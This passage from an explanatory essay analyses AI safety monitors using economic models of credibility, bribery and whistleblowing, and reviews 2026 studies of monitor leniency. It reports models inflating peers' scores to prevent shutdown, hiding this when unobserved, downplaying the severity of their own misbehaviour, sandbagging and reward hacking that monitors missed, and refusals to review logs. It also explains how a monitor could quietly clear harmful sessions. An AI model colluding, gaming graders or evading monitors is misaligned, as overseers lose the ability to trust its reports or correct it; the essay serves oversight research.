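Suppose the company thinks its monitor is probably honest but sees a 10% chance that it never flags real harm. The ratio for an alarm falls only from 18 to 16.2, because such a monitor would raise no more false alarms than the usual 5%. The ratio for a clearance nearly doubles, from 0.105 to 0.2. If the company instead sees a 10% chance that the monitor gains from alarms, the ratio for an alarm falls from 18 to 9.5, and the ratio for a clearance stays at 0.105.

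A company that worries only about collusion should therefore discount clearances and keep trusting alarms almost as before, while one that worries only about overeager accusers should do the opposite. If a company gives each suspicion a 10% chance, the ratios become 8.6 and 0.2, and both reports lose about half their strength as evidence. The common view that clearances deserve more suspicion than alarms assumes that monitors are more likely to protect agents than to accuse them falsely. That may be true, but it needs evidence about monitors beyond the possibility that they have motives.

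A monitor's track record is not enough to settle whether its reports should be believed. In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while, since this builds trust that it can later exploit by lying about something important. If an enemy would behave exactly like a friend on small matters, a company that starts with a 10% suspicion that its monitor is an enemy should still have a 10% suspicion after a thousand correct reports on small matters.

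Concern for its reputation probably deters a monitor from false alarms more than from false clearances. Someone usually investigates an alarm, so a monitor risks exposure each time it raises a false one, but nobody may ever find out that it cleared a harmful session. A patient monitor could conceal harm for years without losing credibility, whereas it could use a spectacular false alarm against a rival only once or twice. This is a reason to be more suspicious of clearances even if monitors are equally likely to be biased in either direction. The reason is weaker if the company audits clearances, or if alarms arrive faster than anyone can investigate them.

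### Evidence that a monitor can withhold but not forge

Everything above concerns reports that the company has to take on trust, such as a bare score of "suspicion: 9 out of 10". If a monitor instead reports that "the 212th command copied the customer database to an outside server", a reviewer can check the claim against the company's own logs, whatever the monitor's interests are.

Milgrom analyses this kind of evidence with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase, because a buyer who sees that something is missing assumes the worst about it. A salesman with excellent goods therefore shows everything. Buyers then infer that a salesman who holds something back has less than excellent goods, so a salesman with good ones does better to show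 everything too, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality down to the worst product.

The proof relies on the buyer being able to tell that something is missing. With a monitor, that depends on the form of the report. A gap is obvious if the company requires a finding on each of a session's 300 commands. But if the monitor submits only what it considers relevant, nobody can tell whether it found nothing, left something out, or never looked. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a later review of this theory, Milgrom (2008) asks whether sellers who have to pay for tests will run too few. The same question applies to a monitor that can avoid bad news by not opening a file.

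Reviewers also have limited time. In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A reviewer who asks a protective monitor for five excerpts that support its clearance should expect the five most reassuring in the session. The reviewer should infer that everything else is no better than the worst of those five, and that some of it could be terrible.

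Alarms and clearances differ most in what it takes to prove them, and this would be true even if monitors had no bias towards either. One command can be enough to prove an alarm. A clearance is correct only if none of the 300 commands was harmful, which no excerpt can prove. If exactly one was harmful, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 10% chance of seeing it.

Checkable evidence can also make alarms more credible when they come from a monitor that gains from raising them. Suppose the company requires the fourth monitor to cite a command with every alarm, and a reviewer confirms the citation for 80% of its true alarms and 1% of its false ones. A confirmed citation is then 80 times as likely for a true alarm as for a false one, so it raises the combined ratio from 1.9 to 152 and the chance of harm from 0.19% to about 13%. However, the reviewer would have to check about 50,000 alarms.

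A monitor with a grudge could mislead a reviewer with true evidence. For example, it could cite a command that deletes branches from a shared server and leave out the user's message asking for the deletion. The reviewer should therefore be able to read the messages surrounding the command, and should take the command from the original log in case the monitor altered it. Monitors with opposed interests can also help. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied people who compete to influence a decision with verifiable information. They found that a well-informed decision-maker who knows what each party wants may not need the competition. One who lacks that knowledge can't generally rely on competition alone, but needs less knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the deletion example, a monitor that wants to defend the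 agent has a reason to produce the user's message that its accuser left out.

Many real reports fall between a bare score and a proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says most earlier theory assumes that senders either can't lie or can say anything. It studies senders who can lie but lose something by doing so. A monitor that writes an explanation of an alarm is often in this position. It can invent the explanation, but specific claims give a reviewer something to disprove, so a monitor that expects to be checked has more to lose by inventing them. Falsely reporting "nothing suspicious found" carries much less of that risk.

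## Can rewards and penalties make a monitor report honestly?

A company with a biased monitor could try to change what the monitor gains from each report. Economists have worked on this since the 1980s, mostly with human inspectors, auditors and police officers in mind. They keep finding that a reward large enough to stop an inspector from hiding violations also gives the inspector a reason to invent them.

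### An owner, a supervisor and a contractor

The standard model comes from a 1986 paper by the economist Jean Tirole. It has a principal who owns a firm, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who checks on the agent. Suppose the agent is a contractor whose job takes 20 hours in easy conditions and 30 in hard ones. The contractor knows the conditions, but the owner sees only the finished job. In easy conditions, the contractor can bill for 30 hours and be paid for 10 hours of work that they didn't do.

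The owner sends a supervisor, who either finds proof that conditions were easy or finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it. Since the proof would cost the contractor 10, the contractor will pay up to 10 for a report of "nothing found". A self-interested supervisor whose pay doesn't depend on the report will take the bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, explain that the owner can outbid the contractor only by paying the supervisor the full 10, which makes the supervisor a "bounty-hunter" who collects everything the owner would have saved.

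An AI company has one advantage over this owner, because preventing a leak may be worth far more to the company than hiding it is worth to the monitor. But a monitor that shares the agent's goal gains from staying silent even without a bribe, so the company can't catch it by looking for one.

### Setting the reward and the penalty

Suppose that hiding a true alarm is worth 10 to the monitor. Reviewers investigate every alarm and confirm all the true ones, but they also wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones. The reward for a confirmed alarm must be at least 10, or the monitor gains more by staying silent. With a reward of 10, a false alarm earns the monitor an average of 2. Reviewers expose the other 80% of false alarms, so the penalty for each exposed one must be at least 2.5 to cancel that gain.

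Both numbers rise quickly if reviewers also fail to confirm some true alarms. The table assumes that reviewers still wrongly confirm 20% of false alarms, and that the monitor loses its 10 whenever it raises a true alarm, whether or not reviewers confirm it.

| True alarms that reviewers confirm | Smallest reward | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 6.7 |
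| 25% | 160 | 40 |
| 20% | none works | none works |

In the last row, reviewers confirm true and false alarms equally often, so no payment can encourage true alarms without encouraging false ones just as much. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, which models the same problem in court, also concludes that rewards work only if the legal system is precise enough.

The 20% is an average, but a dishonest monitor would invent the kind of alarm that reviewers tend to believe. If it finds a kind that they confirm 60% of the time, the penalty has to rise from 2.5 to 15.

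A high penalty also silences honest monitors that aren't sure. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 3, a false alarm loses the monitor 0.4 on average, so a monitor with no bias would raise an alarm only if it put the chance of harm above 3.8%. A penalty barely above the minimum could therefore suppress alarms like those in the 100,000-session example, which were right only 1.8% of the time but still worth acting on at a cost ratio of 500.

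### Is it better to tolerate bribery or extortion?

Tirole showed that, in some circumstances, a principal loses nothing by paying enough to rule out bribery. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) describe circumstances in which the principal does lose by doing so. They define bribery as a supervisor taking a payment to misreport in the agent's favour, and extortion as a supervisor getting a payment by threatening to misreport against the agent. If the agent won't pay and the supervisor carries out the threat, they call it framing. For a monitor, hiding a true alarm is something like bribery, and raising a false alarm is something like framing.

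In one model, a worker either works or shirks, and the supervisor finds proof of work, proof of shirking or nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof alone but can with the worker's help, just as a police officer can swap a blood sample more easily if the driver cooperates. When the supervisor finds nothing, the two can fabricate proof of work and split the worker's bonus. To prevent this, the firm has to pay the supervisor for reporting "nothing found". But a supervisor who has found proof of work can then earn that payment by hiding the proof, or demand money from the worker for reporting it.

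The firm can prevent both bribery and extortion by giving the worker the same bonus for "proof of work" and "nothing found", but this wastes much of what the supervisor learned. Unless the worker has all the bargaining power, the firm does better to let some bribery happen. A worker with no proof has to pay part of the bonus as a bribe and so ends up with less than a worker with proof, which preserves some of the incentive to work. Extortion takes money from people who did work, so the firm never gains by allowing it. The published version, *Bribery versus extortion* (2010), keeps both conclusions.

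The case for tolerating bribery doesn't apply to a monitor that protects an agent because they share a goal. The agent pays no bribe, so the monitor's silence doesn't deter misbehavior. The case against extortion applies better. If a monitor flags an agent just as often when the agent behaves as when it doesn't, the alarms give the agent no reason to behave.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, rank the offenses differently. They would punish bribery and framing as heavily as possible and leave extortion unpunished. Khalil and colleagues point out that this model relies on outside enforcers who can't be corrupted, and that allowing extortion does little harm if officers rarely have a chance to frame an innocent person. For an AI company, that chance depends on how often harmless sessions look incriminating, which may be quite often for safety tests.

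### Outside auditors and harsh punishments

An honest outsider can reduce the reward a company needs to offer. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares an internal auditor who costs nothing but may collude with an external auditor who is expensive but never colludes, and finds that the best contract may send the external auditor at random. Suppose an outsider has a 5% chance of discovering a hidden alarm, and the monitor's penalty for hiding it is 100. The average penalty for hiding it is then 5, so a reward of 5 is now enough. The smallest penalty needed for an invented alarm also halves, to 1.25.

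The same paper finds that punishing the manager more severely raises the bribe the manager will offer, and therefore the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Harsher treatment of flagged agents could similarly give a protective monitor more reason to hide alarms. Suppose hiding an alarm is worth 10 to the monitor if the company pauses flagged agents and 50 if it deletes them. The reward and the penalty would then both have to be five times as large under deletion. This is one reason to begin with a mild response to alarms. Another is that a pause is easier to undo.

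Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find another problem with harsh punishment when several people could accuse the same offender. An offender who faces a huge punishment avoids wronging many people at once, so a victim can infer that the others probably have no complaint. But each person is more willing to accuse when they expect others to accuse too. Reports then depend heavily on guesses about what others will report, and can become almost uninformative about the crime. One remedy in the paper is a smaller punishment.

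If there is no honest outsider, two corruptible supervisors may be able to police each other. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 model, an agent who gains 10 from a cover-up can offer two supervisors at most 5 each. When their reports differ, the principal fines the liar more than 5 and pays the truth-teller more than 5. Each supervisor is then better off telling the truth, whatever the other does. The scheme can fail if the supervisors can talk to each other.

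Two AI monitors would be harder to set against each other. Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating. Also, two supervisors have to split a bribe, but two monitors that share the agent's goal each get the full benefit if the agent succeeds. The reward for reporting honestly would therefore have to exceed 10 instead of 5.

### When the agent can retaliate

An agent may also be able to punish the monitor. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a case in which a principal relies on unverifiable messages from a monitor, and the agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes after every alarm and at no other time, the agent can infer from each intervention that the monitor raised an alarm, so it can threaten to retaliate only when the monitor does so. The agent may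 also lose nothing by making the threat, since it never has to carry it out if the monitor stays quiet.

A principal can protect the monitor by responding less predictably. Suppose that retaliation lowers the monitor's payoff by 20. If the principal intervenes after every alarm and no clearances, raising an alarm lowers the monitor's expected payoff by the full 20. If the principal instead intervenes after 80% of alarms and 30% of clearances, an alarm raises the chance of retaliation by only 50 percentage points, so the expected loss falls to 10. The agent also has to retaliate against monitors that kept quiet, or its threats stop working. But the principal now ignores a fifth of all alarms and disturbs a lot of harmless work, which is reasonable only if the intervention is minor, such as an inspection.

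For today's coding agents, retaliation is a less obvious worry than what the agent learns from an intervention. Claude Code, for example, gives blocked agents a reason, which would show a hostile agent what the monitor can detect. Randomly choosing which flagged actions to block would make this harder to learn, but it would let some of them through.

### Do rewards for whistleblowers produce false reports?

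The United States pays whistleblowers who expose procurement fraud, tax evasion and financial fraud. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* notes that false reports haven't been a major problem for several of the US programmes, though critics often predict that rewards will attract them. In a review of the wider debate, Spagnolo and Nyrerod find that many claims about rewards, including some by important institutions, have no empirical support or contradict independent research.

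Experimental results are more mixed. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found in the laboratory that money made people significantly more likely to report wrongdoing and did little to displace their other motives. But Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found that offering employees of Afghanistan's education ministry money to report absent colleagues could backfire, and attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others.

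Protecting whistleblowers can lead to more false reports, even without a reward. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), protection that was easy to obtain increased both truthful and fraudulent reports. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The discussion-paper version (2017) calls the easy standard "belief-based" and finds that a stricter "fact-based" one reduced the problem. A company faces a similar choice if it wants to avoid penalizing its monitor for honest mistakes. Forgiving any alarm that the monitor might have believed protects dishonest monitors as well as uncertain ones.

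The American record is decent evidence that rewards needn't cause a flood of false reports, at least when courts check the claims and fraud carries a penalty. It is weaker evidence about AI monitors. A human whistleblower often risks a career by speaking up, which probably discourages frivolous reports. A monitor faces no such risk and can raise thousands of alarms in a day.

### What can a company pay a model?

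The economic models assume that the supervisor values the payment. In reinforcement learning, a reward only adjusts the AI model. The model doesn't keep or spend the reward, and there may be no more rewards after training. Its preferences may also change from one session to the next, so the company may have no stable figure, like the 10 in the example, on which to base the reward.

The arithmetic still describes what training would favour. If a developer uses a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2.5, and gives nothing for clearances, a monitor that flagged every session would average the same score as a perfectly accurate one, so training would not favour accuracy. The developer would need a larger penalty or some reward for correct clearances.

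Rewarding monitors that were already honest also creates a different problem when the monitors are AI models. In Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to pay both for refusing bribes. Training rewards cost a developer almost nothing, but they change the model that receives them. An honest monitor that earns points for alarms may learn to look for excuses to raise the alarm.

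A monitor could also learn to prioritize high scores from its grader, the process that scores its outputs, over detecting harm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to spot because, as long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what they intend.

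The researchers got around this by making models believe that the two disagreed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that implied the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

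| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes in a second test, which tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator. The effect can vary a lot between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two other models with copies that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and measured how much the grader's supposed preference shifted each one's coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

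None of these models was acting as a monitor, the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Still, a monitor that learned the same habit would flag too much if it expected its grader to reward alarms, and too little if it expected complaints about interruptions. Ordinary grading may well teach it to flag too little, because reviewers who check only alarms will penalise false alarms but not misses.

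A reward-seeking monitor could have some advantages for the company. It might respond strongly to rewards, and it would have less reason to sacrifice its score to protect another model. Tirole's supervisor is just as selfish, and the right payments still produce honest reports. But the payments have to continue, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may not keep behaving well where no grader is present. If nobody grades most clearances, a monitor that can tell which ones someone will check could do perfectly on test cases and still clear harmful sessions in use.

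A developer could measure this by adapting the o3 experiment to train one copy of a monitor to believe that its grader rewards alarms and another to believe that its grader rewards clearances, then showing both the same sessions. The more their reports differed, the less either copy's reports would depend on what happened in the sessions.

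## Do AI monitors in fact go easy on themselves or on other models?

The economic models assume that monitors are biased. Researchers tried to measure this bias in several experiments in 2026, and most found some leniency. Leniency can have different causes, and a fix for one may not address another.

One possible cause of leniency is familiarity bias, where a monitor more readily accepts its own work or work that resembles it. Another is learned leniency, where training has made the monitor too forgiving or too reluctant to cause trouble. The monitor may also be role-playing, treating an artificial scenario as a story and acting as a loyal colleague. A fourth possibility is deliberate collusion, the only one that requires the monitor to recognise the harm and clear it to benefit the other system. A developer might fix familiarity bias by changing how the monitor receives its material, but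 that wouldn't stop deliberate concealment.

### A model reviewing what it has just done

Users often ask a coding agent to check its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI handle such requests. The models rated actions, such as a patch (a change to a program's code), for correctness or risk. In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the others, it appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

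The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own, and the effect seemed stronger for bad work. The researchers could check the ratings of some patches by running the software's tests. In a new conversation, a model rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply.

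Some of the shifts were much larger. When a model had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, it was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch in one of the self-review settings. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

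This kind of leniency weakens a monitor's clearances more than its alarms, as in the earlier example of a monitor that suppressed half its true alarms. A model can be lenient toward its own work without having a motive, and the results fit familiarity bias better than collusion. Telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A model trying to protect itself would presumably have used that information. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a forerunner of the study, also found the bias in actions that the models hadn't chosen. Models that researchers had forced to click a link in a scam email rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

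The effect was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so models may recognise their own work in some way that labelling an action as theirs doesn't trigger, though the experiment can't show how. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models were scheming. They warn that models that aren't scheming can still fail in ways that look like collusion, so such failures don't prove scheming.

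The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When the researchers put another model's patch in place of the monitor's own, the monitor again ranked working patches above failing ones 99% of the time. A developer who tested a self-reviewing monitor only on other models' patches would expect about 1% of these comparisons to go wrong, but in use 8% to 11% would.

Gabriel Wu, an alignment researcher, asked whether monitors were easier on themselves than on other models, since the main comparison varied the format and not the author. Wu added that a fair test would have to account for some models acting worse than others. Comparisons between pairs of models suggest that monitors do go easier on themselves, but only in the self-review format. In a new conversation, they showed little extra leniency towards their own work.

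The bias isn't universal, either. In one test, the ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written. Seven were harsher on average when the format implied that the essays were their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. The tests were also short and simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Do models favour their own family?

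A company can avoid the self-review problem by running the monitor in a new conversation. But the monitor may still be the same model as the agent, or come from the same developer. Researchers have reported for several years that language models acting as judges choose their own answers too often, a bias they call self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that many of these judges were simply confused. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes pick its own bad answer by chance. To test this, they took cases where the judge's answer was worse than its competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model. If the judge chose the bad answer just as often, its preference didn't depend on who wrote it.

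Across 16 models and nine datasets, this kind of uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. After correcting for it, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had favoured its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time on one set of requests, but only 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. More favouritism remained for Gemma 2 9B, which started at 43.5% and still showed 22.9 points.

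Those judges are old and mostly small, but two tests of newer ones also had mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Across 7,489 decisions, the judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, even after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were.

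In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, a Gemini judge scored Gemini's responses about one point higher than GPT-5 and Claude judges did. But the Gemini judge was about 0.7 points more generous than the average of the other two across all responses, so perhaps only 0.3 points of the gap reflect favouritism. GPT-5 and Claude were each about 0.12 points too hard on their own responses.

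A judge can also be lenient to every agent it reviews. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), language-model judges disagreed with human reviewers about 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model and the language of the task. The judges tended to be more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances, such as when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. This makes their clearances less reliable but doesn't favour any particular agent.

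These comparisons can distinguish favouritism from confusion and from general leniency. They provide little evidence about collusion, because a bad mark would have no consequences for the model that received it.

### When a bad score would shut another model down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, added consequences to the grades. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as employees of an invented AI company. In one scenario, the model marked 20 of another model's answers, and the company would retire that other model if its score fell below a threshold. In another, the model graded a year of poor financial results and had information that the lowest grade would trigger a shutdown. The researchers chose the material so that honest marking would always lead to a shutdown.

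Nobody asked the model to protect its peer. It learned from a company file or a stored memory whether the two had worked well together, and the researchers compared good, mixed and bad histories. All eight models protected their peers in some way, even those with a bad history, but protected cooperative peers more. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models inflated scores to keep a peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

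The paper's best-known figure, a rate of up to 99%, seems to come from a test in which models could interfere with the shutdown itself, not from a test of scoring. It therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often monitors file false clearances.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused openly to do work that would lead to a shutdown, and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient, but it does less damage than an inflated score because the company knows it has no report and can ask someone else.

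Familiarity bias can't easily explain these results, because the models treated equally bad work differently depending on the peer's history. Some models also scored the work accurately when they believed people were watching and inflated the scores when they didn't. Either collusion or a model playing a character who colludes would produce this pattern.

The critics mostly object to reading a motive into the results. In *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (Axios, 2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says that models learn from human data and that people are "protective by default". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it's more likely that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised the scenario as a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and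 doesn't imply an intrinsic motive.

The researchers considered several explanations, including role-play and "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study in which models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, but Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said that her study's prompts contained no such language. Still, a file about a trusted colleague who is about to be shut down gives the model a strong hint about the kind of story it is in.

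Other researchers have since repeated the experiments on five of the models. The effect of a good history reappeared in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. They also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. The four models they tested in this version protected the human about as much as the AI.

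That counts against special loyalty among AI systems. It fits learned leniency better, since a model that has learned to avoid getting anyone fired would inflate both scores, and it also fits role-play. A monitor that inflates scores this way could still let a dangerous agent through, but the company might reduce the problem by not telling the monitor what a low score will trigger.

Models' responses also depend heavily on small details of the scenario. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested how four models made decisions about a shutdown, with and without information about a peer. Adding that information raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. These figures measure self-protection, so they are only indirect evidence about false reports on other models. Yang also found that some models overrode the instructions, some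 refused on principle and some complied fully.

### Reporting a teammate who cheats

Some models report other agents readily. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams of three and gave them programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. In 140 of the 420 teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did it. The researchers then checked whether the agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user.

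| Model | Agents that reported the teammate | Agents that cheated themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% to 97% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% to 20% | 77% to 100% |

The cheating rates in the table are for the teams with the cheating teammate. The reporting ranges include both teams that were told about an auditor and teams that weren't.

The bottom row doesn't show that the five models were protecting a teammate. Nobody had assigned them to monitor anyone, so their silence didn't amount to clearing the teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message. The other four mostly cheated too, and an agent that considers a shortcut acceptable has little reason to report it. A monitor that shares an agent's standards could be lenient for the same reason, without any wish to protect the agent.

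Half of the teams knew that a human auditor would review the chat containing the teammate's confession. Agents reported the teammate about as often with an auditor (31%) as without one (29%). If agents had been hiding the confession from people, more of them should have reported it when they expected an auditor to find it. But the teammate faced no punishment, so the experiment can't show whether the Claude models would have been as forthcoming if their report meant the teammate would be shut down.

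### Which monitor would a model choose?

A model could also influence its oversight by choosing who checks it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or a human one. The tasks tempted the models to follow a misleading hint, exploit a leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each full session and decided which cases should be reported.

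When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of those cases on average. When their evaluation depended on using the tools, they made about 47% more reports than there were cases to report, so at least about a third of the reports must have been unnecessary. Rewarding reports produced false alarms here, much as the economic models predict.

Most of the models preferred the AI monitor, often with the explanation that it was more efficient and the problem was minor. Golchin and Wetter then offered four monitors: an AI and three human reviewers (junior, senior and lead). The tool descriptions were identical apart from the names. Among the humans, the junior reviewer received the most reports and the lead almost none. The DeepSeek models still favoured the AI, while gpt-oss-120b switched mainly to the junior reviewer, as did Kimi K2.6 for two of the three kinds of misbehaviour.

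Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models were seeking the most lenient monitor. That is plausible, but neither the junior nor the AI was described as more lenient, and an employee who wanted to report a small mistake would also go to a junior colleague before bothering the head of the department. The test therefore can't distinguish a search for leniency from ordinary workplace etiquette.

The severity ratings are better evidence of a problem. Golchin and Wetter write that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. According to their appendix, GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high in severity, and the models labelled 474 of those low. The models did disclose these cases, but a company that sorted the reports by those labels would have ranked nearly all of them last.

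The models had the same definitions of severity as the judge, so they weren't just using the words differently. They may have been downplaying the problem or misjudging how much the hint had influenced them, since models can't always describe their own reasoning accurately. GPT-5 also makes mistakes. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask the same models to rate another model's misbehaviour. If they called that minor too, the cause would be general leniency.

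Golchin and Wetter note that in other research, a trusted model monitors an untrusted one. These tests are staged, so they provide better evidence of a monitor's error rates than of its real motives.

### Can AI investigators blame their own developer?

Companies and outside evaluators also use models to investigate incidents. METR did so when it examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. METR acknowledged that the analysis would suffer if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately underperformed.

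In September 2026, researchers tested whether AI investigators favour their own developer. They used the logs of a real incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents set up a message board on a little-known German wiki. Twelve models had up to two hours to work out what had happened and write a report. The researchers compared each report with 38 findings from an earlier human investigation. The best models covered about half of those findings.

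OpenAI's models did much worse than the others on six findings about where the agents came from and how OpenAI responded. To test whether this was favouritism, the researchers made the logs implicate Anthropic instead, replacing "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" throughout and changing the network addresses to match. If OpenAI's models had been protecting OpenAI, they should have become more willing to name the developer.

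On average, the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty to a particular company, although GPT-5.6 Sol's score for attributing the incident rose from 15% to 24%, the direction expected from favouritism. The results fit a general reluctance to blame any AI developer better than loyalty to OpenAI. Some omissions may also have come from poor choices about what to include. When the researchers allowed longer reports, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of all the findings rose by six percentage points.

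With only three runs for each model and time limit, the test could have missed a modest bias. The grader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, could also have hidden some loyalty to OpenAI if it gave less credit to reports that blamed Anthropic, because that would have lowered the scores in the altered version.

Changing the names may not have been enough, either. In the self-review experiments, telling a model who had written a patch made little difference, but whether the model had actually written it made a large difference. The altered logs said "Claude", but OpenAI's agents had still written the messages, and an OpenAI model might respond to the familiar style despite the label. A stronger test would use a second incident that another company's agents had caused.

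## How many alarms are false, and what do false alarms do to reviewers?

Reviewers often can't tell whether a monitor is biased or just makes mistakes. False alarms waste their time in either case, and a company has a limited number of reviewers. The amount of time wasted depends on the monitor's error rates, which researchers have measured directly on labelled collections of transcripts and less directly on real work.

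### Tests on labelled transcripts

METR uses monitors to check its own evaluations of new models. It tested its monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5% because it estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms in the time an evaluation allows. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking, which is cheating to get a better score on a task, and 78% of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

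METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of the transcripts in MALT to establish what had happened in them. METR had found the reward hacking by looking into odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some AI classification. The test leaves out any cheating these methods missed, so the 87% is a share of the cheating METR knew about.

The monitors also missed some cases that METR calls obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

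A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging. Better models may not catch much of the remaining sandbagging. METR suspects that many sandbagging behaviours never show up in an agent's visible output, and its monitors caught less sandbagging when they couldn't read the agent's reasoning.

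Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, so a company relying on them would get neither alarms nor clearances.

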